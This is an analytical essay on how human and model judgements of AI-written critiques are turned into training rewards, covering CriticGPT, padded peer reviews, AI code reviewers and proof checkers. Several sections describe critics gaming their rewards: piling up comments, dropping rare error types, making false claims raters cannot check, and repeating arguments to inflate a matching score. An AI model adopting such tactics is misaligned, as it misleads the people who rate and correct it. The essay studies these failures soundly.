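A reward for catching the planted error puts D last but can't rank A, B and C against each other, so it orders only three of the six pairs, while the overall ratings order all six.

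A caught-or-missed reward would also encourage critics to list everything they can think of. Longer critiques are more likely to catch an error, and McAleese and colleagues found that models which hallucinated problems more often also caught more errors, both planted and naturally occurring. Suppose each comment has an independent 15% chance of hitting the planted error. Four comments would catch it 48% of the time and twelve would catch it 86% of the time, so a critic rewarded only for catches would write twelve, even if most of them were wrong.

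The other qualities matter more as critics improve. If the gold critique always mentions the planted error and each of the three model-written critiques does so half the time, independently, then on average three of the six pairs contain one critique that caught the error and one that missed it. If the models catch it 80% of the time, only about 1.6 pairs do. In the other 74% of pairs, raters must base their preference on something else. Asking contractors to plant errors that an existing critic sometimes missed helped limit the number of such pairs.

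### Results on planted errors

To compare models with people, McAleese and colleagues had contractors review answers containing errors that someone else had planted. The contractors could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. Other raters, who could see the reference description, then compared the human critiques with the models'.

Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, a lead of over 240 Elo points. They also clearly preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. CriticGPT caught the planted error most often, followed by ChatGPT, with people far behind both. The paper shows these catch rates as bars without numbers. An appendix plot of the models' rates has an axis marked only at 70% and 80%, so the models' rates probably all fell between 60% and 90%.

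Catching the error could account for most of this preference. Suppose raters always preferred the critique that caught the error, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. If a model catches a share $m$ of the errors and people catch a share $h$, raters prefer the model's critique with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m - h}{2}$$

A preference of 80% would then need a gap of 60 percentage points, such as 85% against 25%. If the real gap was smaller, raters must also have liked something else about the models' critiques.

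The signal may well reward thoroughness too. The most important reason McAleese and colleagues give for why people did worse is that they wrote shorter reviews. People also sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some of the errors were hard. A shorter review is more likely to miss the planted error, and it may also look less careful to a rater comparing it with a longer one.

### Results on naturally occurring errors

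The naturally occurring errors came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. Raters again had a description of the known error. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals of 60.5–65.1% and 59.6–65.8%. The usual 95% intervals would be about 58–67% and 57–69%, so both results are still clearly above 50%.

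CriticGPT's lead over people was much smaller on errors that a person had already spotted than on planted errors, probably because the spotted errors were easier for people to find, so human critiques missed fewer of them.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human critiques and to ChatGPT's by almost the same margin, which implies that they liked the human and ChatGPT critiques about equally. But human critiques contained many fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than either model's. CriticGPT's contained substantially fewer than ChatGPT's, though McAleese and colleagues concede that its rate was still "quite high". They show these rates, too, only as bars, so the table gives only their order.

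| | Human | ChatGPT | CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Fewest | More | Most |
| Nitpicks and hallucinated problems | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred on planted errors | Least | More | Most |
| Preferred on naturally occurring errors | About level with ChatGPT | About level with human | Most |

OpenAI attributed CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT on naturally occurring errors partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems. That is a benefit of training on overall ratings, since a reward only for catching the known error would have given the critic no reason to drop either. But raters still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones with fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems, so they must have tolerated some of these in exchange for better coverage or something else they liked.

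### Errors the critic learned to leave out

For most of the project, McAleese and colleagues judged their critics mainly by how many planted errors they caught. In an appendix, they checked how well this performance carried over to naturally occurring errors, using the share of critiques that raters considered comprehensive. CriticGPT without the search did better relative to ChatGPT on planted errors than on natural ones. They report that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted ones, but they don't say which types.

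This could happen even if raters followed their instructions perfectly. Suppose contractors nearly always plant errors that produce wrong results, and rarely ones that make the code slow. A comment about slow code then almost never matches the reference description, so the rater has to decide without help whether it is serious or a nitpick. If raters often decide it is a nitpick, the reward model learns to give such comments a low score, and the critic stops making them, even for programs whose main problem is speed.

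The critic could probably still find some of these errors, since the search, which forced it to write more comments, generally improved results on both planted and natural errors. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant errors that look more like the ones models make naturally, but leave this to future work.

Planted errors could also teach a critic to look for signs that somebody has edited the code, such as a line in a different style. To check for obvious signs, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers did this poorly, though accuracy rose steadily with model size. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted error about 54% of the time, so they can't have relied entirely on the clues the classifier used.

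### Overstated problems

CriticGPT also stressed security in critiques other than the "/safedir" one. The three critiques that McAleese and colleagues published contain seven specific comments, five of which mention a security risk, and all three critiques end with a statement that the issues need to be fixed. Some of this emphasis is natural because the tasks came from a study of security, and three critiques are too few to show how common exaggeration was.

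Ratings could encourage exaggeration. The form had no question about it, and raters who believe an overstated warning may even rate the critique higher for catching something severe. However, the paper doesn't compare CriticGPT with ChatGPT on exaggeration, so the tendency may instead come from CriticGPT's starting model.

Newer general-purpose models do the same thing. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review scientific papers, and identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the models' reviews but not in the human ones. Three of them explained most of the incorrect criticisms:

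- The models didn't know the usual methods of the subfield.
- They lost track of material in long papers and supplementary files.
- They were too critical of minor issues, which they inflated.

### How much length and style count

McAleese and colleagues said they planted errors partly because "a number of stylistic factors" affect preferences and may make models look better than they are. They didn't measure how much style mattered, but Goldberg and colleagues tested one aspect of it, length, in a randomised trial on peer reviews.

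Researchers took ten reviews of ten papers and made a longer version of each without adding any useful content. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions and turned headings into introductory sentences. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 evaluators to judge either the short or the long version of one review.

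The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on the seven-point scale, against 3.73 for the originals. Coverage, the criterion closest to comprehensiveness on the CriticGPT form, showed the largest effect of any criterion. The padded reviews scored 0.83 points higher for coverage on a five-point scale, although they covered nothing the originals didn't.

If one person who saw the long version and one who saw the short version are picked at random, the long version gets the higher score 64% of the time, with ties broken at random. That is equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points. Useless padding can therefore raise ratings about as much as replacing human critiques with CriticGPT's, which led by 91 points on naturally occurring errors.

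The comparison probably exaggerates the danger for CriticGPT. The evaluators in the trial saw only one version of a review, whereas CriticGPT's raters saw four critiques side by side, which makes repetition easier to notice. The raters also had instructions to favour concise critiques and had to score each one for wordiness. After training, CriticGPT was more concise than ChatGPT and raters still preferred it, so a preference for longer critiques can't explain that result. It could explain part of CriticGPT's lead over people, who wrote shorter critiques.

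Longer critiques can also have more substance. *On the peer review reports* (2023) compared 85,093 publications for which data on reviewers' reports were available with a control group of more than 12 million others. Papers with longer reports tended to receive more citations later. The paper's interpretation is that longer reports ask for more improvements, though reviewers may also write more about papers that interest them. A reward model that did not reward length at all might fail to reward some of the substance that often comes with it.

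Rewarding clear writing is easier to justify, because raters can check a clear comment more quickly. It becomes a problem when raters treat good writing as evidence that the claim is true. Layout probably gave CriticGPT little advantage over ChatGPT, since the researchers gave both models the same prompt, which they had adjusted by hand so that ChatGPT would follow the required format.

### What readers like about AI reviews

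Two 2026 studies of different questions about AI reviews of scientific papers both found that the reviews were better than human ones in some ways and worse in others.

The AAAI-26 conference gave every main-track paper a clearly labeled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and from the people who ran the reviewing. Respondents rated statements about each review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows how much higher or lower AI reviews scored than human ones on eight of the nine criteria.

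| The review… | AI minus human |
|---|---|
| identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| raises points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| is thorough | +0.48 |
| includes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| contains technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |

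So respondents thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors but also made more errors themselves, much like ChatGPT's critiques compared with human ones. A single overall score would have hidden this, and whether the AI reviews came out ahead would have depended on how much each respondent minded false claims.

Part of the AI reviews' advantage may be unrelated to their content. They gave no score or recommendation, while human reviewers could recommend rejection. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors give lower ratings to reviews that recommend rejecting their papers, which could help explain why authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than the other respondents did. The survey was also voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from AI, whereas CriticGPT's raters did not know who had written a critique.

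Kim and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having outside scientists judge each criticism separately. The scientists rated whether it was correct, significant and well supported, instead of giving one overall rating, so that Kim and colleagues could see where AI and human reviewers differed. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. On a measure that combines all three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human 48.2%.

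The result suggests that raters can have good reason to prefer a reviewer that is wrong more often. But the scores for evidence may partly reflect presentation. The researchers had the AI reviewers support each criticism with quotations and comments. In the example they published, three quotations each come with a paragraph of explanation, while their two examples from a human reviewer are a few sentences long. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, but this didn't limit the length of each one.

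### When a false criticism looks true

A critic can also raise its ratings by making claims that only sound right. Saunders and colleagues had to rule this out when model-written critiques led raters to submit more criticisms. The people who had written the deliberately flawed summaries accepted an average of 0.96 criticisms per summary from raters who saw the model's critiques and 0.62 from raters who didn't, so the critiques helped raters find more real flaws.

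These writers also recorded the criticism they intended, which was an early form of the reference description. But they knew more about the answer than CriticGPT's raters did, because they had written the whole summary. CriticGPT's raters had only altered code that ChatGPT wrote, and didn't know whether the rest was right.

Suppose raters add 3 points for a severe problem that they believe is real and subtract 3 for one that they recognise as fake. If they recognise a false claim with probability $d$, making it changes the expected rating by

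$$3(1-d) - 3d = 3 - 6d$$

A false claim about a line that the rater can easily test might have a $d$ of 90%, and would lower the critic's score by 2.4 points. A false claim about the behaviour of an obscure library might have a $d$ of 20%, and would raise the score by 1.8. Training on such ratings would teach the critic to make false claims that raters can't check instead of ones they can.

The same problem affects the measured rate of hallucinated problems, because it also comes from raters. Suppose an untrained critic makes 50 false claims and raters recognise 40 of them. After training, it makes 40 and raters recognise 20. The measured number has halved, but the real number has fallen by only a fifth. McAleese and colleagues don't report an independent check, such as having experts with unlimited time review a sample of comments that raters had accepted. CriticGPT's lower rate therefore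 means that raters noticed fewer hallucinated problems, and the true improvement could be smaller.

Raters sometimes believed false claims. OpenAI listed among CriticGPT's limitations that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem. Neither the paper nor the announcement reports whether training made CriticGPT's false claims more convincing. OpenAI trained it with less compute than ChatGPT, which would have given it less opportunity to learn to mislead raters. More convincing false claims can't explain its higher catch rate on planted errors, because raters could check those catches against a written description.

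### How far a reference description protects the ratings

The reference description was the main defence against these problems. Raters who could see it should have preferred a plain critique that found the planted error to a polished one that missed it. The higher agreement between raters is consistent with this, as are the poor results of training without planted errors.

Some rough numbers show how much protection to expect. In the simple model from earlier sections, raters who agree 75% of the time prefer the better critique 85% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.76. Use this for the value of catching the planted error, and use the effect of padding in the trial, 0.58, for the value of superficial polish. The results depend on which critiques caught the error:

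| Comparison | How often raters prefer the critique named first |
|---|---|
| Plain critique that caught it, plain one that missed it | 85% |
| Plain critique that caught it, polished one that missed it | 77% |
| Polished critique that caught it, plain one that also did | 64% |

With these numbers, a description keeps polish from deciding most comparisons in which only one critique caught the error. It has no effect when both caught it, which happens more often as critics improve. Polish probably had a smaller effect in practice, given the instructions about concision.

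Raters may also give known errors only limited weight. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers sent reviewers a fictitious medical manuscript with deliberate flaws, then asked editors to rate the reviews. The ratings were only somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each reviewer reported. The editors may have had good reasons to value other things in a review.

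A description of the planted error helps raters least with false claims about the rest of the answer. It might make those claims more believable, if raters who confirm a critique's main point then tend to trust its other points. Researchers could test this by adding a false comment to a random half of the critiques that caught the planted error and showing the description to only some of the raters. If the false comment lowered ratings less among raters who saw the description, the description would be making them less careful about the critique's other claims.

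## Whether preferred critiques lead to better judgements and repairs

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help people grade ChatGPT's answers, but a critique can be preferred in comparisons without helping them grade. McAleese and colleagues assumed that contractors who catch more bugs produce better labels, and that better labels produce a better model. They mention that this could fail if a critic removes some human biases but introduces new ones, because consistent biases in the labels can harm training. They ran smaller tests of whether critiques help people, with mixed results, rather than training a model on labels made with a critic's help.

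### Editing CriticGPT's draft

In one test, contractors reviewed code with CriticGPT's critique filled in as a draft. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added their own, so they mostly filtered what CriticGPT had found.

On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred these aided critiques to unaided human critiques 60.4% of the time (69% confidence interval 58.0–62.8%, or roughly 56–65% at the usual 95% level). The aided critiques were substantially more comprehensive than unaided human critiques, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained more nitpicks and hallucinated problems than unaided human critiques, but fewer than CriticGPT's.

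Deleting a comment can't make a critique more comprehensive, so the contractors must have deleted mostly the right ones, or made up for wrong deletions by adding comments. CriticGPT can also avoid spurious claims by writing less, but then its critiques become less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues found that the teams achieved a better tradeoff between comprehensiveness and spurious claims than CriticGPT or ChatGPT could at any length setting.

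The overall ratings don't reflect this improvement. CriticGPT alone beat unaided people 62.8% of the time, slightly more often than the teams did. The confidence intervals overlap, and the paper doesn't report how often raters preferred teams to CriticGPT directly, so raters may have liked the teams' critiques as much or slightly more. But they had noticed fewer nitpicks and fake problems in the teams' critiques, and should have clearly preferred them if they cared much about those flaws. Either raters gave false claims little weight, or the contractors' editing made the critiques worse in some other way. Training a reward model on ratings like these would do little to make it favor the cleaner critique.

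Starting from a draft may also have discouraged contractors from looking for other errors. They added few comments, and the teams covered no more than CriticGPT did. Having contractors review the code before they see the draft would test this, but it would take more of their time.

### Rechecking "flawless" answers

The second test comes closer to the critic's intended use, because people graded answers instead of writing critiques. In McAleese and colleagues' recheck of answers rated "flawless", reviewers with a critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of the cases where CriticGPT had reported a problem, compared with 6% for second raters without critiques. CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer, without the search. It had learned to review code, but most of the tasks did not involve code.

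The two groups of answers are not matched, because the 6% figure is for "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT could spot bad answers at all, the ones it flagged were worse than average, so unaided raters would have marked down more than 6% of them.

How much more depends on the share of answers CriticGPT flagged, which the paper doesn't give. The table shows the extreme case, in which CriticGPT flagged every answer that unaided raters would have marked down.

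| Share of "flawless" answers flagged | Highest possible unaided rate among flagged answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 25% | 24% |

If CriticGPT flagged only a quarter of the answers, the choice of which answers to recheck could in principle explain the whole difference, even if the text of the critiques added nothing. This is unlikely, because CriticGPT would need to have flagged every answer that unaided raters would mark down. If CriticGPT flagged most of the answers, the critiques must have had a large effect.

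Critiques could also have persuaded contractors to mark down good answers, since OpenAI's trainers sometimes believed hallucinated problems. A fairer experiment would use only flagged answers, withhold the critique from a random half of the reviewers, and have experts decide which answers were really flawed. Adding some deliberately false critiques would show how easily reviewers believe them.

Even if most of the increase from 6% to 24% came from choosing which answers to review, that choice would still be useful. At a rate of 6%, a second rater has to read about 17 answers to find one that deserves a much lower rating, compared with about four at 24%.

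The researchers could also use the reward model to choose which answers to recheck first, because critiques with high scores were more likely to have caught a problem. The paper gives no figures for this, but the finding is still some of the best evidence that the reward model had learned something useful. It compares CriticGPT's critiques with each other, so the mismatch between the two groups of answers doesn't affect it. But the people who decided whether there was a problem had read the critiques, so a convincing false claim could have received both a high score and the reviewer's agreement.

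### Picking the correct program

In a third experiment, McAleese and colleagues could check people's judgements against the truth. They sampled ChatGPT many times on hard programming-competition problems to get pairs of programs, one that passed the problem's test suite and one that failed. A critic wrote one critique of each program. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which program was correct, and couldn't run the code.

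The critiques did not help significantly. Contractors who saw them did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance.

The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation. Finding a correct solution took many samples, while the critic got one attempt at each program and usually couldn't spot the bug. They did little to investigate whether more attempts would have helped. The critic was also an early version, about the size of GPT-4, and didn't use the search.

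This experiment was in some ways harder for the contractors than the other experiments. They had to judge two programs, each with a list of alleged problems, in less than half the time they usually took to write a critique. A false complaint about the correct program could mislead them as much as a true complaint about the faulty program could help them.

An experiment like this could easily miss a small benefit. If unaided contractors are right 60% of the time, and a critique exposes the bug in one pair out of ten, accuracy can rise to at most 64%. Detecting that increase reliably would take more than 2,000 judgements in each group. So critiques may still be slightly useful on hard problems, but the result doesn't support the idea that critiques raters like will also lead them to the right answer.

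Later work at OpenAI suggests that a model can review code usefully with less computation than it takes to write it. Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation their newer reviewer could use, and tested it on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It caught a large share of the severe problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. However, these problems are easier than bugs that nobody has spotted, because a model had already found them once. When the reviewer had less computation, its performance also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

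### Training on preferences or on repairs

A critique can also help a model repair its answer. Yu and colleagues compared two kinds of critics, those trained on preferences between critiques and those trained on the repairs that followed.

For the repair-trained critics, the model that wrote the original answer read a critique and produced five revised answers. The language model Qwen2.5-72B compared each revision with the original twice, swapping their order the second time. Each comparison scored 1 if the revision was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it was worse, and the critique's reward was the average of the ten scores. For the preference-trained critics, Qwen2.5-72B instead read pairs of critiques and chose the better one. The researchers then trained the critics on 56,535 such choices with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the critic using the pairs directly, without a separate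 reward model.

A model supplied these preferences, whereas people supplied CriticGPT's, so the comparison can't show how well human preferences would have worked. To equalise the number of judgements, the researchers gave the preference-trained critics five times as many answers to learn from.

The critics were tested on 2,500 new prompts, with one revision per critique and GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of revisions that GPT-4 preferred to the original, counting ties as half.

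| Critic's starting model | Before training | Trained on preferences | Trained on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

When the answering models revised their work without a critique, they scored 72.6. With critiques from any of the preference-trained critics, they scored within two points of that. Revisions of answers by LLaMA-3-70B, the strongest answering model, scored lower with these critiques (80.4 to 84.8) than without any (87.5).

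GPT-4's opinion is only a stand-in for correctness, but the pattern is similar on tasks with known answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 42% of the original answers were right. Revision without a critique raised accuracy to 54%. With critics based on LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy was 58% before training, 61% after training on preferences and 71% after training on repairs. On the harder MATH benchmark, training on preferences lowered accuracy from 25% to 22%, while training on repairs raised it to 32%.

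Three PhD students also compared critiques of 200 answers, and the revisions LLaMA-2-7B wrote in response to those critiques. Each comparison was between the repair-trained LLaMA-3-8B critic and one of three others. The table shows the repair-trained critic's lead, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Compared with | Lead on critiques | Lead on repairs |
|---|---|---|
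| LLaMA-3-8B before training | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B trained on preferences | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 50.5 | 19.5 |

Of the three baselines, the preference-trained critic came closest to matching the repair-trained critic when evaluators compared critiques. The repair-trained critic led it by 8.5 points, which could be chance with 200 comparisons. But the repairs that followed the preference-trained critic's critiques were no better than those of the other two baselines. Evaluators liked LLaMA-3-70B's critiques least by a wide margin, yet they resulted in repairs about as good as the other baselines'. Among these baselines, the popularity of the critiques did not predict the quality of the repairs.

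Yu and colleagues looked at the critiques to find out why. The preference-trained critic tended to write more thorough analyses, but its suggestions were vague. In one case it criticised the source article instead of the model's summary. In another it advised adding citations to academic studies, and the answering model made things up. A person might recognise the same advice as impractical and ignore it.

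For this reason, the result may not carry over to graders. A grader needs to know whether an answer is wrong and how badly, and a thorough analysis could help with that even if it gives no usable instructions. LLaMA-2-7B was also small and fairly weak by 2025 standards, so it may have needed more explicit instructions than a stronger model would.

The training methods differed in other ways too. Repair-trained critics learned from a numerical reward for each critique, while preference-trained critics learned only which of two critiques was better. The repair reward may simply have been less noisy. Pairs of evaluators gave the same verdict on 73.5–79.5% of the repairs but only 58.5–63% of the critiques, so repairs were easier for people to judge, and they may have been easier for Qwen2.5-72B as well. The choice of judge made little difference unless the judge was very poor. Four alternative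 judges, including the critic's own starting model, also produced critics that scored above 82. Another judge, which picked the better answer only 54% of the time on a standard benchmark, still produced a critic that scored 77.5.

### Comments that developers act on

OpenAI's newer code reviewer comments on real projects, where the person reading a comment is usually responsible for the code. Trębacz and colleagues prioritized precision because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. In December 2025, they reported that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments inside OpenAI. Over 80% of developers' reactions to comments were positive.

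Both figures can differ from the share of comments that were correct. An author may put off fixing a real problem, or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken reviewer, which is easy when a coding model does the editing. Reactions come only from people who bother to leave them. Both figures also exclude bugs that the reviewer missed, so a reviewer could score better by commenting only on obvious mistakes.

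A first reaction can also be wrong. In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz said she had initially dismissed comments on her own code, then found after an hour of close study that the reviewer was right. Experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments had an even harder time, because they hadn't written the code and didn't maintain it. CriticGPT's raters were in much the same position, although the programs they reviewed were far shorter.

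The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to get past its own checks. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. The gap could mean that it raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that people care less about polishing code they didn't write.

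A more direct measure of usefulness is how many accepted code changes later need a bug fix. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer such cases, but they give no numbers and had no comparison group. The models writing the code were probably improving at the same time, which could also explain the drop.

Newer figures from outside OpenAI vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines comments by AI reviewers on public Python projects. Developers resolved 54.8% of 2,267 comments by Codex, 67.2% of 6,778 by Cursor and 72.9% of 45,668 by GitHub Copilot. The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's, but the study counts a comment as resolved if someone marked the discussion as resolved, whether or not the code changed.

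Copilot's higher rate doesn't make it the better reviewer. About 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot's resolved comments dealt more with documentation and alternative ways to write the code. Developers can accept a suggestion about documentation without much thought, but they need time to check a claimed defect.

Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment but never marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer replied that the code was deliberate, and in 67 that the suggestion was incorrect. Many rejected comments were therefore reasonable criticisms made without information about what the project needed. A paid rater without that information would probably have rated them highly.

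Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved, while long, complex ones were less likely to be resolved. But in the peer-review trial by Goldberg and colleagues, padding reviews with useless text raised their ratings. People may reward length when they only have to give a score, but resent it when they have to act on each point. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, and a ready-made change makes a comment easier to accept whatever its quality.

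CodeRabbit, another AI reviewer, seems to do much worse. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 of its reviews, including only those that received feedback from developers, and found that developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. The acceptance rate across all of CodeRabbit's reviews could be higher, because developers who agree with a comment may just fix the code, while those who disagree have more reason to explain themselves.

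OpenAI has since tried to give its reviewer the local knowledge it lacked. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes short written rules that a team can store with its code, such as a warning not to rename a message that another service depends on. In a test with known rule violations, the reviewer found 98% of the required problems when it had the rules and 58.3% when it didn't. This measures something close to critique-bug inclusion, so it can't be compared with the 52.7% of comments that developers acted on. Broadly worded rules could make the reviewer worse because they easily produced noise, and Srikanth advises teams to narrow or remove any rule that keeps doing so.

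## Other ways to turn human judgement of critiques into a reward

CriticGPT's raters ranked whole critiques, and the pairwise loss turned those rankings into scores. Since then, researchers have tried asking people for other things. One approach has experts score each critique on a fixed scale. Another has people write their own critiques and rewards a model for making the same points. (The repair reward that Yu and colleagues used needs no human judgement of critiques at all.)

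### Scores from experts

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs and checks them. The checker is a critic. It reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of the proof's flaws, and grades the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error. The researchers trained it in five steps:

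1. Mathematicians graded model-written proofs on this scale.
2. The researchers trained a first checker with reinforcement learning, rewarding grades close to the mathematicians' grades.
3. Mathematicians read this checker's analyses and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. A second model, which the paper calls a meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores.
5. The researchers trained the checker further, multiplying its reward by the second model's score.

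The first checker's reward depended only on its grade and on following the required format. If the mathematicians gave a proof the grade $s$ and the checker gave it $s'$, the reward for the grade was $1 - |s' - s|$. The checker could therefore get full reward for grading a faulty proof correctly, even if it made up the fault it described.

In step 3, an analysis scored 0 if all the flaws it claimed were wrong and 0.5 if only some were. It also scored 0.5 if the flaws were real but the wording was inaccurate or the grade didn't fit them. Otherwise it scored 1. With this score as $R_{\text{meta}}$, the checker's reward became

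$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if not.

Suppose a proof has one minor gap, so its correct grade is 0.5. The table shows the reward each of four analyses would get if the second model judged it correctly.

| Analysis | Grade given | Reward for grade alone | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | New reward |
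|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real gap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the gap and an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no flaws | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third analysis used to earn as much as the first and now earns nothing. The second model gives the fourth analysis full marks because the rules require it to accept an analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the grade penalises the fourth analysis for missing the gap.

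This reward gives the checker little reason to be thorough, because finding one real flaw that justifies the right grade is enough for the full reward. Mentioning a second flaw can't raise the reward, and halves it if that flaw turns out to be false. That makes sense for a grader, but a person repairing the proof would want to know about both flaws.

With the new reward, the average quality score of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and its grades stayed equally accurate. If every score was 0, 0.5 or 1, the share of flawed analyses fell from between 15% and 30% to between 4% and 8%. However, the second model supplied both the reward and these scores. Training a checker on a model's scores usually raises those scores, so mathematicians might have seen a smaller improvement. Experts gave the finished system's proofs high marks, including 118 out of 120 on the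 2024 Putnam competition, but those results don't show how much the second model contributed.

Shao and colleagues also found that judging an analysis was easier than finding flaws from scratch, which let them automate much of the work. They had the checker analyse each new proof many times and used further model judgements to confirm the flaws it reported. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. They say the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but give no figures.

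### The same idea in 2026

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether rewarding the analysis helps. Experts wrote a full analysis of each proof, separating fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. During training, a second model compared the checker's output with the expert's analysis and gave the output one of four scores. This mostly required comparing two texts, and the second model agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

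A checker trained this way rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for one rewarded only for its verdict, and accepted about the same share of valid proofs (66.1% against 65.5%). The experts' verdicts determined these figures, so the second model couldn't have inflated them. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference on invalid ones is fewer than five proofs. Adding corrected proofs to the training data helped much more.

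The same paper shows how often a correct verdict comes with a poor analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in the full benchmark. It rejected only 55.1% of the invalid proofs with an analysis that matched the expert's, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were poorly justified.

In July 2026, a system from Nvidia reached the gold-medal threshold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 30 points out of 42. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely follows DeepSeek's reward design but drops the reward for self-critique. DeepSeek's proof writer also critiqued its own proofs, and up to 24% of its reward depended on the accuracy of that critique. Nvidia's fine-tuning data still includes a model's judgements of analyses, which make up 52,016 of the 414,890 examples.

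Their results also show why a second model's approval is limited evidence. The system's own checker and a separate panel of models both estimated the system's score at about 32 points, because both gave too much credit to two proofs that the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a "shared blind spot". If DeepSeek's checker and its second model shared a blind spot, the rise to 0.96 would not reveal it.

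### Likeness to critiques that people wrote

Several papers from 2026 score a model's critique by how closely it matches a human one. Their models read two answers to the same question, write a critique comparing them, and pick the better answer. Researchers call such a model a generative reward model, shortened here to "judge". A typical point in a judge's critique is that answer A ignores the word limit and answer B doesn't, whereas CriticGPT listed the faults of a single answer.

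A judge usually gets a reward of 1 for picking the answer that people preferred. But with only two options, it can often be right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that even Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly.

Their remedy was to add a bonus for giving the same reasons as a person. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracts the decisive arguments from the human critique and the judge's critique, leaving out minor points. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer. Precision $P$ is the share of the judge's arguments that match, recall $R$ is the share of the human's arguments that match, and the F1 score combines them:

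$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the human gave two arguments and the judge gave three, including both of the human's, precision is 67%, recall is 100%, and F1 is 0.8. The judge gets a reward of 1 for picking the right answer, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. If it picks the wrong answer, the reward is 0, whatever its critique contains.

The researchers first used recall alone as the reward, and the judge learned to produce very many arguments. When they used F1 instead, it eventually learned to repeat the same argument, so they gave repetitive critiques a score of zero.

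A judge can also lose the bonus by being thorough. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, only that error counts as a human argument. A judge that includes that error and two other decisive arguments has a precision of one third and a recall of 1. Its F1 is exactly 0.5, so it misses the bonus even if the other two arguments are correct.

Scoring was far more reliable with a human critique for comparison. On the 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5-mini agreed with the researchers' label in 24 cases when asked directly whether a critique was correct. Comparing core arguments with the human critique gave the right label in 42 cases.

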